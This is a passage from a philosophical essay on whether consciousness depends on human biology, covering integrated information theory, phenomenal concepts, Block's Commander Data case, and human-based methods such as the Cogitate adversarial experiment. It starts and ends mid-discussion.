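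"Only living things are conscious" is a species-neutral principle. The visitors could satisfy it with or without nerve cells, as long as their chemistry keeps them alive. But the principle is not neutral about substrate, the physical material and structure in which a mind is realized, and it rules out an ordinary computer whatever program it runs. The two kinds of neutrality are easy to confuse because functionalists usually wanted both.

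It is less clear whether the reasons for the principle are neutral. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it also contains carbon and processes information. Phillips makes this point against Block. If we can argue that biology is the level that matters because we have brains and experiences, he sees no reason why we can't argue in the same way from the fact that we are made of elementary particles, or that we process information. He suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the data. A conscious machine, if there could be one, might likewise notice that the only experiences it knew of for certain occurred in silicon, and conclude that living tissue feels nothing. The bare fact that we are alive and conscious therefore gives Seth little support. His account of prediction and self-maintenance gives him more, since a doubter can examine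 it without first agreeing that machines feel nothing. She may ask why keeping a body alive should feel like anything, but then she is disputing a premise rather than showing that the argument is circular.

### Laws for any system at all

A theorist could also try to skip the comparison with human brains and start with experience itself. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, begins with features that are supposed to belong to every experience there could be. In the version that Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues published in 2023, the starting point is that experience exists. The axioms then state that every experience

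- exists for its own subject,
- is specific, being this experience and no other,
- is unified,
- is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more, and
- has a structure.

The theory matches each axiom with a requirement on physical systems. Unity, for example, requires that the parts of a system affect one another in a way that no division into separate parts could reproduce. This is measured by the system's integrated information, which is how much less the system specifies about its own past and future states after it is cut at its weakest point. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

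Integrated information theory makes no reference to humans, brains or life, and its results differ from those of functionalism. A network whose signals never loop back has no integrated information, even if it behaves exactly like a looped network that has plenty. A conventional computer running a perfect simulation of your brain would not thereby have your experiences, because the theory applies to the physical causes and effects in the chips. But some very simple systems would be conscious to a degree. Critics could again raise both of Block's charges, chauvinism and liberalism.

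The axioms of integrated information theory may still rely on the human case, because the theorists found them by reflecting on their own experience. Human introspection might show that human experience is unified, though philosophers dispute even that. It can hardly show that any experience an octopus has must be unified, when most of the animal's nerve cells are in its arms. Tim Bayne, in "On the Axiomatic Foundations of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness" (2018), argues that several of the axioms are not self-evident and that others are too uninformative to constrain a theory. Schwitzgebel, as we saw, also doubts that introspection could reveal which features are essential to consciousness.

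If a species of visitors had loosely connected minds, its theorists might introspect and list disunity among their axioms. They would then deny that we have experiences, as we would deny that they do, and both sides would be relying on introspection. Introspection may be quite good evidence for describing human experience. But using the unity axiom to prove that the visitors feel nothing would beg the question against anyone who doubts the axiom, unless there is a reason for it that doesn't come from human introspection.

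In "Toward a Universal Theory of Consciousness" (2024), Ryota Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa require any theory of consciousness to be universal. Given a complete description of any physical system that changes over time, a universal theory determines whether the system is conscious, using only the system's intrinsic properties and not an observer's interpretation. They model this requirement on physics, whose laws hold everywhere. Most current theories of consciousness fall short because they refer to functions that researchers have identified in brains and do not define those functions for anything else. Kanai and Fujisawa think functionalists could fix this by defining the functions exactly in mathematical terms.

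Lewis's theory cannot meet the demand as it stands, because a complete description of the madman leaves out the other people who make his state pain. Integrated information theory was built to meet the demand, but the rule that a system is conscious if and only if it contains working nerve cells also meets it. Given a complete description of the visitors, we could apply that rule and conclude that they are not conscious, but we would have no better reason to believe that conclusion than before.

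## Whether the word "consciousness" gets its meaning from human examples

A universal theory of consciousness is supposed to identify which systems have a certain property, so the word "consciousness" must first pick out one property. We learned the word from human examples, such as toothaches, dreams and hearing a tune. If these examples give the word its meaning, humans have a role in every theory that uses it, even one whose principles never mention our species.

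### Pointing at experiences

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consciousness by its components or by its causes and effects. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, adds that proposing components at this stage would beg the question against researchers who reject them. Synonyms such as "qualia" don't help, because they are just as hard to define.

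The remaining option is to define consciousness by example. Schwitzgebel's positive examples include the sights and sounds you are now experiencing, a tune you imagine, the fear you felt after nearly crashing a car, a craving for dessert, and dreams, along with the same things in other people. His negative examples include your fingernails growing, your intestines absorbing fat, and your standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" if asked for six times four. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that all the positive examples have and all the negative ones lack.

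The method works only if the learner picks out the right feature. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right. She could conclude that a rectangle has to be on the left, but children don't think like that. Similarly, he asks readers not to settle on "conscious and within 30 miles of Earth's surface", although it fits all his examples. The definition would also fail if the examples had nothing important in common.

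"Conscious and human" also fits all the examples, but the negative examples are human too, so being human doesn't separate the two lists. Adding it is as unnecessary as adding the thirty miles. A kind of brain activity that occurs only in humans could separate them, however. Schwitzgebel wants his definition to leave open whether a snail feels anything when you touch its eyestalk, and it also leaves open whether the visitors feel their burns.

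The case for giving humans this role can be put as follows.

1. We cannot define consciousness by its components or its effects without taking sides on matters that a theory of consciousness should settle.
2. So we have to introduce the word by examples.
3. The examples must be ones that speaker and learner can recognize as experiences before they have a theory.
4. The only examples that all of us can recognize in this way are human.
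5. So human examples fix what our word "consciousness" refers to.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion is modest. The fourth step is true because of who is having the conversation. The argument requires a learner to have experiences of her own, whatever her species. If the visitors have experiences, they could teach their children a word of their own by the same method.

### Water, and why experience may be different

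Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), explained how a word can get its meaning from local samples and still apply to things found elsewhere. People first used "water" for the liquid in their own rivers and wells. They meant it to cover anything that was the same stuff, though they didn't know what made it the same. Chemists later found that it was H₂O. So the ice in a comet has always been water, and a clear liquid with a different composition isn't water even if everyone mistakes it for water.

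Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". According to Putnam, neither they nor we are mistaken, because their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. The substitution test reveals no problem here, because each population used its own samples to fix what its own word refers to.

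On this model, human experiences would be to consciousness what Earth's rivers are to water. The inquiry would start with them, but they would not be what makes something conscious. Scientists would discover the underlying nature of our experiences and then check whether the visitors had states of the same nature. If not, the visitors would not be conscious, just as XYZ is not water.

Many philosophers accept the first part of this story but resist the last step. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) agrees that if twin-water has a different material basis from water, it isn't water. But he holds that discovering a different material basis for Martian experience would not show that it wasn't experience: "if it feels like phenomenality, it is phenomenality". Kripke had noticed the same contrast between heat and pain. Something can feel hot without being hot, because heat is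 distinct from the sensation by which we detect it, but anything that feels like pain is pain.

Philosophers who hold this view often say that we think about our experiences with phenomenal concepts, which we apply by having and noticing the experience. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, compares these concepts to quotation marks. He says we use the mental equivalent of "that experience: …" and fill the gap with an experience we are having or imagining. Balog, in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, holds that the experience is literally part of the thought. On her view, when you look at a red flower and wonder whether it looks this way to other people, your concept of the reddish look contains an instance of that look.

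Physicalists can use phenomenal concepts to explain why an experience doesn't seem to be a brain state if it is one. On this view, we can think about a single state in two very different ways, either by using the experience itself or by describing the brain, and we can't tell from the thoughts alone that they are about the same thing. This would explain why zombies, creatures physically like us but without experience, seem conceivable even if they are impossible.

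But if the concept of consciousness is just "anything like this", with no description of brains or functions, we can't tell from the concept how to apply it to a being unlike ourselves. The phrase is clear enough among people who are built the same way, but with the visitors we have to ask in what respect they must be like us.

### Commander Data

Block developed this difficulty with Commander Data, an android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether a scientist may take Data apart without knowing how to reassemble him. Block's version of Data matches us in everything people know about the mind from common sense, so damage causes a state that makes him complain and avoid whatever damaged him. He may differ from us in ways that only psychologists know about, such as exactly how much brighter a light must become before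 he notices a change. His brain is made of silicon chips, and his states share no physical properties with our conscious states except those also found in objects such as toasters.

1. We have no reason to think that every being with our everyday psychology must share some deep physical property with us. So, as far as we know, Data is possible.
2. Having our everyday psychology is a reason to think that a being is conscious, but we could learn things that cancel this reason even if the being's psychology is just as it seemed.
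3. A fundamentally different physical makeup is not, by itself, enough to justify the belief that Data is not conscious.
4. Nothing else we know justifies a belief about it either way, and we have no idea what sort of evidence would.

To support the second premise, Block imagines an android in which the role of pain is played by a state that, in humans, merely regulates the pituitary gland. Learning this would weaken our reason for thinking that the android feels pain, although it would still behave exactly as before. We could not make a similar discovery about Data, because his silicon chips correspond to nothing in us, conscious or unconscious.

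Block admits that he has no real argument for the fourth premise and hopes that readers will find it obvious. The premise holds up in at least one test. In humans, the felt strength of a sensation is proportional to the strength of the stimulus raised to some power, whether the sensation is the brightness of a light or the fullness of a mouth stuffed with wads of paper. If Data's responses don't follow this law, he may feel nothing, or the law may apply only to human brains. We couldn't tell which without first knowing whether he is conscious.

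Brian McLaughlin objected that behaviour matters to us only as a sign of what is inside. He argued that we are sure human babies are conscious, although they function very differently from adults, but would not say the same of a robot that functioned just like a baby. Once we know that Data's insides are nothing like ours, his behaviour should no longer persuade us that he is conscious. Block agrees that a shared makeup is a large part of our reason for believing in other minds. But he thinks Data may behave like us because Data has experiences like ours, whatever physical form they take.

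Block thinks this is harder than the ordinary "hard problem" of explaining why a certain brain state should feel like anything, because it puts physicalists in an awkward position. They could say that consciousness is a deep physical property, which Data lacks. They could also say that it is a disjunction, the property of having either our kind of physical state or Data's, or that it is the everyday organization we share with him. On either of these last two views Data would be conscious, but Block doubts that anyone could have a good reason to hold them. We accept that water is H₂O because it explains things, such as why ice floats, but disjunctions rarely explain anything. When molten glass hardens without forming a crystal lattice, we don't redefine freezing as "forming a lattice or doing what glass does". Identifying pain with everyday organization might explain why people in pain say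 "ouch", but not any effects of pain that aren't already part of common sense.

So the only physicalist theory we could have reason to accept excludes Data, though we have no evidence against the theories that include him. Block doesn't conclude that Data feels nothing. He imagines Data replying at his trial that our not knowing how to find out whether he is conscious is no reason to think he is a zombie, and that he doesn't know how to find out whether we are conscious either. This reply applies the substitution test, and it seems fair.

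### Three candidates for one concept

Block assumes there is a fact about whether Data is conscious, even if we can never discover it. Balog's "hardest problem" is how there could be such a fact if physicalism is true.

She supposes that a certain human experience, P, always occurs with a state of the nervous system, N, which only humans have. In humans, N implements several functional states. One of them, F1, also occurs in fish, where different nerve cells implement it. Another, F2, is more abstract and occurs in humans, fish and robots. In humans, P, N, F1 and F2 always occur together. If someone forms a phenomenal concept by attending to P, which of N, F1 and F2 does it pick out?

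| If the concept picks out | Humans | Fish | Robots | The visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | have P | lack P | lack P | lack P |
| F1 | have P | have P | lack P | have P if they have F1 |
| F2 | have P | have P | have P | have P if they have F2 |

If P is pain, the top row implies that no fish has ever felt pain from a hook, and the bottom row implies that a robot could be in agony. We can't distinguish the rows by pointing at human examples, however many people we include, because every human state that is an example of P, N, F1 or F2 is an example of all four.

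Scientists normally deal with this sort of problem by varying the sample. If all our examples of pain were stabbing pains, we might mistake the basis of stabbing pain for the basis of pain, and we could correct the mistake by studying a dull ache. Papineau considers whether a "silicon doppelganger", a being organized like us in detail but made of silicon, could provide the same kind of check. We would prick it with a pin and ask whether it hurt. But we already know that it would say yes whether or not it felt anything, because it is organized like us. Papineau concludes that taking its word would beg the question.

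He seems to be right. Someone who thinks that pain requires human nerve tissue has no independent reason to treat the doppelganger's "ouch" as a report of pain. Dismissing it as empty noise would be no better, since that assumes that pain requires such tissue.

Papineau argues that we can take other people's word about their pain because they share the relevant physical properties with us, and he applies the same test to all humans. If surgeons replaced the pain mechanisms in someone's brain with silicon parts, she would be as human as before, but her reports would be no more use than the doppelganger's for deciding whether pain depends on tissue or organization. If men and women turned out to have different neurons for pain, with the same organization, women could rely on other women's reports but not on men's. The examples that fix the reference of "pain" happen to be human, but they matter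 because of their physical makeup.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Papineau draws a more radical conclusion than Block. He thinks nothing makes a phenomenal concept refer to the physical state rather than the functional one, so there is no fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain.

Papineau compares the word "pain" to an Inuit word for whale oil. In the story, traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works like whale oil. The word covers the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. Speakers had never needed to choose between these meanings, so their past usage doesn't settle which one the word had. Papineau thinks the meaning of "pain" is unsettled in the same way, because phenomenal concepts refer to whatever they track in human beings, and there they track several properties at once.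 He says the same of "conscious", and he doubts that the phrase "like something to be" draws a sharp line among cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones.

Peter Carruthers reaches a similar view about animals by a different argument. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, explains it with the example of a person who calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". In her town, these neighbourhoods have both little poverty and few guns. To find out which of the two she is responding to, we could take her to a country where they don't occur together and see which places she applies the phrase to. "Conscious" works like her phrase, except that we can't show anyone a monkey's mind to see whether they would call it conscious. In a blog post, *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers argues that it wouldn't help to ask what a monkey would judge about its own states if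 it could reflect on them as we do. Such a monkey would have a far more human mind than any real monkey, so we would learn nothing about real monkeys from its answer. He concludes that there is no fact about whether monkeys are conscious, and says the same of human infants.

Carruthers doesn't think we lose much by this. In his lecture slides *The problem of animal consciousness* (2018), he asks us to suppose that we know everything about how the mind of a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee works. Calling the animal conscious would then only put it in a category, and would tell us nothing new about it. He would rather ask how different minds work and how much such minds matter morally. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, traces Carruthers's view to his combining phenomenal concepts with the global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when its content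 is available to many parts of the mind at once. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, replies that the same argument would work with other cognitive theories of consciousness and therefore proves too much.

Nicholas Shea has suggested another way to choose between the candidates. Suppose the person in the example predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter because it's "that sort of neighbourhood", and she is usually right about such things. Her phrase then probably refers to whatever makes her right, which is more likely to be the lack of poverty than the lack of guns. We reason with "conscious" too, for instance when we expect people to remember what they experienced and to forget what they registered without experiencing it. But Birch doubts that this can decide between a functional state and the nerve cells that carry it out in us, because each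 explains our success equally well at its own level. To decide, we would need successful predictions about beings that have only one of the two. But we could count predictions about the memories of conscious insects as successful only if we already assumed that insects can be conscious.

Block replies to the comparison with whale oil by contrasting consciousness with water. Deciding how broadly to use the word "water" settles whether heavy water is water. But if we decide to use "conscious" narrowly, so that it doesn't apply to Data, we can still wonder whether what goes on in him feels the way our experiences feel. Papineau answers that we can wonder about this only because we are imagining pain as something over and above the physical and functional states. Someone who knew what the petroleum product was made of and what it was for could equally ask whether it was whale oil, and we would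 think that he had missed the point.

Their disagreement comes down to whether it makes sense to ask how Data feels once we know everything about his makeup and organization. Most people would say it obviously does. Papineau agrees that it seems to, even to him, but he regards this impression as an illusion that physicalists have to live with.

### Balog's answer, and the dualist's

Balog argues that the indeterminacy is an illusion, and first points out how strange it would be. "Heat" was once indeterminate between temperature and the total amount of heat in a body, and physicists replaced it with two better concepts. But by Papineau's own account, we could never form two better phenomenal concepts of pain, one for the tissue and one for the function, because both would contain the same experience. The indeterminacy would also differ from the vagueness of "red", which has borderline cases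 as well as plenty of clear ones.

Her main objection is that Papineau's position is unstable. He says that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and that only our word is unclear. But if pain is a definite state and our concept of pain refers to it, the concept can't be indeterminate between N and a functional state F, because at most one of them is that state. To keep the indeterminacy, Papineau would have to deny that there are any definite experiences, which he doesn't want to do.

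Balog's own solution relies on her view that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it is about. Only experiences can enter a concept in this way, because we can attend introspectively only to what we experience. So if pain is N, attending to pain puts N into the concept and leaves out F, which isn't an experience. If pain is F, attending to it puts F into the concept and leaves out N. The concept refers to the right state in either case, although nobody could tell which state that is by studying our brains.

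Papineau would probably ask why we should think that one of the two is the experience and the other isn't. When you attend to a toothache, you attend to an instance of both N and F, and he could agree that it is perfectly definite while denying that it belongs to one kind rather than the other. Balog assumes that it does, so her solution would beg the question against him if it were meant to prove him wrong. It is stronger as a defence, because Papineau had argued that physicalists must accept indeterminacy and she has described a way for them not to. But even if she is right, and the visitors' burns either hurt or don't, we can't tell which by examining our concept, so we still don't learn which row of the table we are in.

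Dualists, who hold that experiences are not physical, avoid the problem more easily. For them pain is a further property that accompanies N and F, and it is what we pick out when we attend to a pain. Russellian monists, who hold that the basic ingredients of matter have an inner nature that is mental or close to it, can give a similar answer. As Birch explains, both views posit a special property that fits our ordinary idea of experience, so they can easily say what "consciousness" refers to. The water model works on these views, because we fix the word's reference by a local sample and it applies wherever the same property occurs. But dualists are no better able to find out whether the visitors have that property.

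Functionalists who define "pain" by its causes and effects have a third way to avoid this problem, because they can look for those causes and effects in any being. However, Lewis's version also requires a population to which the being belongs.

### If the reach of "conscious" is unsettled

Most of us think it matters a great deal whether an animal feels what happens to it. Birch asks what becomes of this view if physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts have to accept that "conscious" is indeterminate.

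1. If a being feels it when its interests are met or thwarted, we should give those interests higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly without experiencing anything.
2. For many animals, including birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses, whether their interests deserve this priority depends on whether the states in which they register good and bad things are conscious.
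3. "Conscious" is indeterminate between a state of the nervous system that these animals lack and a functional state that many of them have.
4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses, which groomed the wound until she numbed it with a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where they had been injured and preferred one where they had received the anaesthetic. The acid was clearly bad for them in some sense. But if Papineau is right, the question of whether it hurt has no answer, so no further experiment could settle it.

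People who keep octopuses still have to decide how to treat them. Birch considers letting each person choose whether to treat such animals as conscious, as long as they stick to their choice, but then the fate of an enormous number of animals would depend on an arbitrary decision. We could instead treat every indeterminate case exactly like a definite one. But if we could save only one of two beings from torture, and only one was definitely conscious, we would seem to have some reason to save that one. Giving definitely conscious beings priority or extra weight, however, would favour animals that share our kind of nervous system.

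Birch then asks us to imagine a species of bird that evolves the ability to reflect on its experiences and on ethics. The birds form a concept of consciousness from their own case, and it is indeterminate whether that concept refers to the functional state they share with us or to the bird neurons that carry out that state in them. By the reasoning we used about birds, they conclude that mammals are not definitely conscious, and they give our interests less weight. Here the substitution test does produce a conflict. If a human and a bird could save only one of two injured animals, a dog or a crow, they would disagree about which to save, and the only reason either could give is that one animal was built more like the speaker. Birch calls this "taxonomic chauvinism". He doesn't treat it as evidence against physicalism, since a theory with bleak consequences can still be true.

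Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues that if experience reduces to something physical or functional, consciousness may not be uniquely important even where the word has a definite meaning. If the word refers to a certain rhythm of neural firing that combines information from across the brain, aliens without neurons would not be conscious. But they might combine information in some other way that was just as remarkable and played the same part in their lives. We could then learn for certain that they weren't conscious without learning that they lacked anything important. Lee would call the question of whether they are conscious empty. Papineau's complaint was that such questions have no answer, whereas an empty question can have an answer that doesn't tell us where any important boundary lies.

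Lee imagines a community whose word "conscious" works almost exactly like ours but narrowly excludes lobsters, which we may suppose our word narrowly includes. Both communities accept the sentence "If lobsters feel conscious pain, it is wrong to boil them alive," but only ours would conclude from it that boiling lobsters is wrong. Lee's view allows that the property their word picks out may matter as much as the one ours picks out, contrary to the common-sense view that they have failed to notice something that matters.

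To support this, he imagines scientists who have no experiences themselves and who know everything about how we and the aliens work. He doubts that they would see a large difference between the two. If physicalism is true, these scientists know exactly which property consciousness is, which we don't, even though they have never been in pain. Someone who still trusts our judgement over theirs because we have felt pain must think that having an experience teaches us how much it matters without teaching us what it is. That isn't absurd, but physicalists need to explain how it could be true. Lee mostly sets ethics aside in the paper, but he observes that we normally think real pain is worse than a zombie's imitation because there is a large natural difference between them, so anyone who argues that the difference is smaller should expect some trouble in ethics.

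### Do the human samples beg the question?

Someone could try to turn the role of human examples into an argument against the visitors.

1. Human examples fix the reference of "conscious".
2. So a being is conscious only if it has the property that those examples share.
3. The property they share is a state of nerve cells.
4. The visitors have no nerve cells.
5. So the visitors are not conscious.

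The first two steps are acceptable if the examples share a single property. A person who thinks that the visitors are conscious can accept both, as most physicalists and dualists do. The third step begs the question by identifying that property with a state of nerve cells. The human examples also share several functional states, and they support those equally well, so a doubter needs a reason from outside the examples to prefer nerve cells. An argument that puts a functional state in the third step, and concludes that the visitors are conscious because they have it, begs the question just as badly. Independent evidence about what nerve cells or functions contribute to experience can repair either argument, but the meaning of the word doesn't provide that evidence.

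Papineau's view also doesn't support the conclusion that the visitors lack consciousness. If "conscious" is indeterminate in their case, it is neither true nor false that they are conscious. Inferring "they feel nothing" from "our word doesn't clearly apply to them" mistakes a gap in human usage for a fact about the visitors. Their own word might not clearly apply to us either, but our burns would hurt as much as they do now.

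## What evidence from humans can show about other minds

Researchers have so far tested theories meant for every possible mind mostly on humans. To learn what nerve cells or functions contribute to experience, they need subjects whose experiences they can find out about. They can flash a picture for a few hundredths of a second, ask a volunteer whether she saw it, and compare her brain activity when she says yes and when she says no. They can also train a monkey to press one lever for "seen" and another for "not seen", but anyone who doubts that monkeys have experiences will also doubt that pressing a lever reports one.

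### The human-first method

Chopra (2026), in *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, argues that evidence from humans is the right place to start. He borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea of an observation sentence, such as "It's raining", which speakers in the same circumstances reliably agree about. Even physics depends on such sentences, because somebody has to read the instruments. When a person says "that was painful", others can agree on what she said, and hardly anyone doubts that she felt something. If a chatbot prints the same words, we can agree on what it printed, but we still need to find out whether the words report an experience. With people, researchers can also check reports against behaviour, brain recordings and the effects of drugs and injuries.

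Chopra's method has five steps.

1. Choose something measurable that goes with consciousness in humans, such as the brain activity that accompanies seeing.
2. Build a model that predicts it, so that from a stimulus and a brain state we can work out what the person will report.
3. Test the model on people. Everyone expects anaesthetics to disrupt consciousness, so predicting that earns a model little credit. A surprising prediction that comes true earns much more.
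4. Apply the model to other systems, with as much confidence as it has earned.
5. Look in those systems for unexpected behaviour that should be there if the model is right.

Chopra's hypothetical example of a surprising success is using a theory to predict that stimulating a certain part of the brain at a certain frequency will make people see red where they would normally see green. No theory has had such a success, so he considers current claims about conscious machines premature.

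He compares the method to looking for water on a distant planet. Astronomers learn on Earth which wavelengths of light water absorbs, then look for the same pattern in the planet's light. But they know why water absorbs those wavelengths, and the reason has nothing to do with Earth. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why any brain process goes with an experience, so we can't yet tell which features of the human pattern are specific to humans.

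Chopra considers the objection that experience might require biology. He replies that if the biological ingredient affects what a system does, predictions from the human model will fail for machines, and those failures will show that something is missing. If it makes no detectable difference, no observation could bear on the question, so he sets it aside as "idle". That is a bleak conclusion about whether the visitors' burns hurt, but the question may still have an answer.

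This method uses humans as evidence without making them fundamental to the theory. Chopra prefers them to animals for practical reasons, since humans can talk and few people doubt that they have experiences. The visitors could write the same paper with themselves in the first step, and the two research programmes would not conflict until one reached the fourth step.

### Which likeness counts

We already make a small extrapolation whenever we judge that another person is in pain. Schwitzgebel, in *Two Dimensionalism about Other Minds* (2025), revisits John Stuart Mill's account of this inference. When a mosquito bites me, a bump rises, I feel an itch and I scratch. When it bites you, I see the bump and the scratching but not the itch. Mill inferred the itch on two grounds, that other people behave as he did and have bodies like his.

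Block's "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, distinguishes the roles of our mental states, which are the computations our brains carry out, from their realizers, which are the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Other people resemble us in both ways, so we rarely have to ask which resemblance matters for consciousness. Block raises this question in the paper and also discussed it in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll.

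1. To decide whether any alien being is conscious, we have no choice but to extrapolate from ourselves.
2. We can extrapolate from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them.
3. We have no reason to favour one over the other.
4. So if a being is like us in only one of these respects, we don't know whether it is conscious.

Block uses "mechanism" to mean how a system works, not what it is made of. An abacus works the same way whether it is made of wood or iron, whereas an electronic calculator gets the same answers in a different way. Neurons that used different ions might still work as ours do. One mechanism that interests him is the way the brain turns electrical signals into chemical ones and back, though he calls its link to consciousness speculation.

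Something can resemble us in only one of the two respects. A clump of human brain cells in a dish has our mechanisms but does very little, whereas Commander Data behaves as we do with none of our mechanisms. The visitors are in Data's position, at least if whatever they have instead of nerve cells works differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses Block's observation that emphasizing roles (what mental states do) makes consciousness more plausible in machines, while emphasizing realizers (the mechanisms that fill those roles) makes it more plausible in simple animals. Schwitzgebel calls Block's position two-dimensionalism, because it justifies doubt about any being that isn't like us in both respects. A one-dimensionalist thinks the right causes and effects are enough, perhaps because the simplest assumption is that whatever comes between them in us also comes between them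 in other beings.

Block told Carroll that if he had to assign probabilities, he would give each option 50 per cent. It's hard to see what justifies that number. If we list computations, mechanisms and materials as three options, the same reasoning gives each a third, and we have no basis for deciding how many options to list. If we have no reason to favour either option, assigning even odds adds information we don't have.

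Block describes evidence that would count against a stronger version of the first step, the claim that likeness to humans at the right level is our only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. Chatbots learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their points of view, so we should expect them to sound as if they had one. But if engineers removed all such text from the training data and the machine still expressed a first-person point of view, Block thinks this would have some convincing force, even though its mechanisms would be very different from ours. We would still recognize the evidence by its likeness to what people say, so Block can keep the weaker claim that we start from ourselves.

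He also tells his students a short story, "They're Made of Meat", in which silicon beings travel the universe looking for other minds and find us. They can't believe that meat thinks, and they decide to suppress the discovery. They wrongly treat our unlikeness to them as evidence that we don't have minds, when it only removes one reason to think we do.

### A being without feature B

Schwitzgebel is less hopeful than Chopra about how much we can learn from the human-first method. In *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), he notes that a recent review listed 22 major theories and predicts that researchers will add new ones faster than they can reject old ones.

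Everyone who studies consciousness relies on introspection, including researchers who would rather not. People can tell whether they have a bad headache, but they are much worse at telling whether they feel their shoes when they aren't thinking about them, and theories differ over cases like this. Relying on introspection also risks assuming that there are no experiences that their owners cannot introspect, which would beg the question against integrated information theory. And the beings who can introspect may be a small and odd minority of those who are conscious, so treating human introspectors as typical would need a separate argument.

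Another reason is that the features of a human brain tend to occur together. Higher-order theorists, for example, hold that a state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it, rather than when its content becomes widely available in a global workspace. In people the two may nearly always happen together, and researchers can't change one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose researchers overcome these problems and establish that some feature X is necessary and sufficient for consciousness in humans. Humans also have features A, B, C and D, and lack E, F, G and H. Strictly speaking, the researchers have learned that X is necessary and sufficient for consciousness in beings that have A to D and lack E to H. Schwitzgebel asks what we should say about a being without B.

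Suppose a visitor has a global workspace (X) but no nerve cells (B). At least three rules fit everything the researchers found.

| Rule | Person awake (has X and B) | Person under deep anaesthesia (has B, lacks X) | Visitor (has X, lacks B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is enough for any being | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Consciousness takes both X and B | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
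| Beings with B need X, and other beings need something else, X′ | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious only if it has X′ |

Testing more people won't help us choose. Call the first rule R₁, the second R₂ and the human results H. Bayes's theorem gives

Pr(R₁ | H) / Pr(R₂ | H) = [Pr(H | R₁) / Pr(H | R₂)] × [Pr(R₁) / Pr(R₂)].

Both rules make the human results equally likely, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who thought R₁ three times as likely as R₂ before the experiments should still think so afterwards, however many people the researchers tested. The human results don't show whether a being without B is conscious. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) describes a white paper that calls a similar worry the "Human Benchmark Problem", and adds that the human case could even mislead us.

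Humans differ from one another, and any background feature that a conscious person can lack isn't necessary for consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and a few people are born without one. They have trouble with balance and speech, but they are conscious. People can also be conscious without limbs, eyesight or the ability to form new memories. We can't use this method to rule out features that every living person has, such as nerve cells, a metabolism and an evolutionary history, and these are the features in dispute when we ask whether aliens or machines are conscious. If we replaced someone's neurons one at a time, she might still say she was conscious, but we would have no more reason to trust her report than that of Papineau's silicon doppelganger.

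We would learn more from an explanation. Every heart William Harvey dissected was made of muscle, but once we understand that a heart moves blood by squeezing it past valves, we can see that a plastic pump would also work. Similarly, if we could explain why a workspace gives rise to experience without appealing to nerve cells, we could stop worrying about B.

R₁ is also simpler than its rivals, which is some reason to prefer it. But "X is enough" leaves open whether X includes details such as the size of the human workspace or the fact that it serves an animal with drives. Schwitzgebel points out that, on the most generous reading, any shared workspace would be enough, including the smallest one that someone could program into an ordinary computer.

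### What 256 people showed about two theories

All of this assumes that we know what X is, but researchers don't, even for humans. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a large experiment by the Cogitate consortium. Defenders of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count against them. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

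The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these, 120 lay in fMRI scanners, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants watched for particular targets, so only some kinds of picture mattered to the task in any one block. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity that goes with seeing a face from the activity that goes with looking for one.

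| Question | Workspace theorists expected | Integrated information theorists expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reflect what a person sees? | The front of the brain has to | The back does, and the front adds nothing | Both regions reflected whether it was a face or an object, but only the back reliably reflected which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Steady activity at the back throughout | None of 655 frontal electrodes showed the two predicted bursts, and 25 of 657 at the back tracked the duration |
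| Which areas synchronize? | The front, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas at the back with each other, for as long as the picture lasts | Nothing lasting at the back. The front synchronized on one measure, but not on the one chosen in advance |

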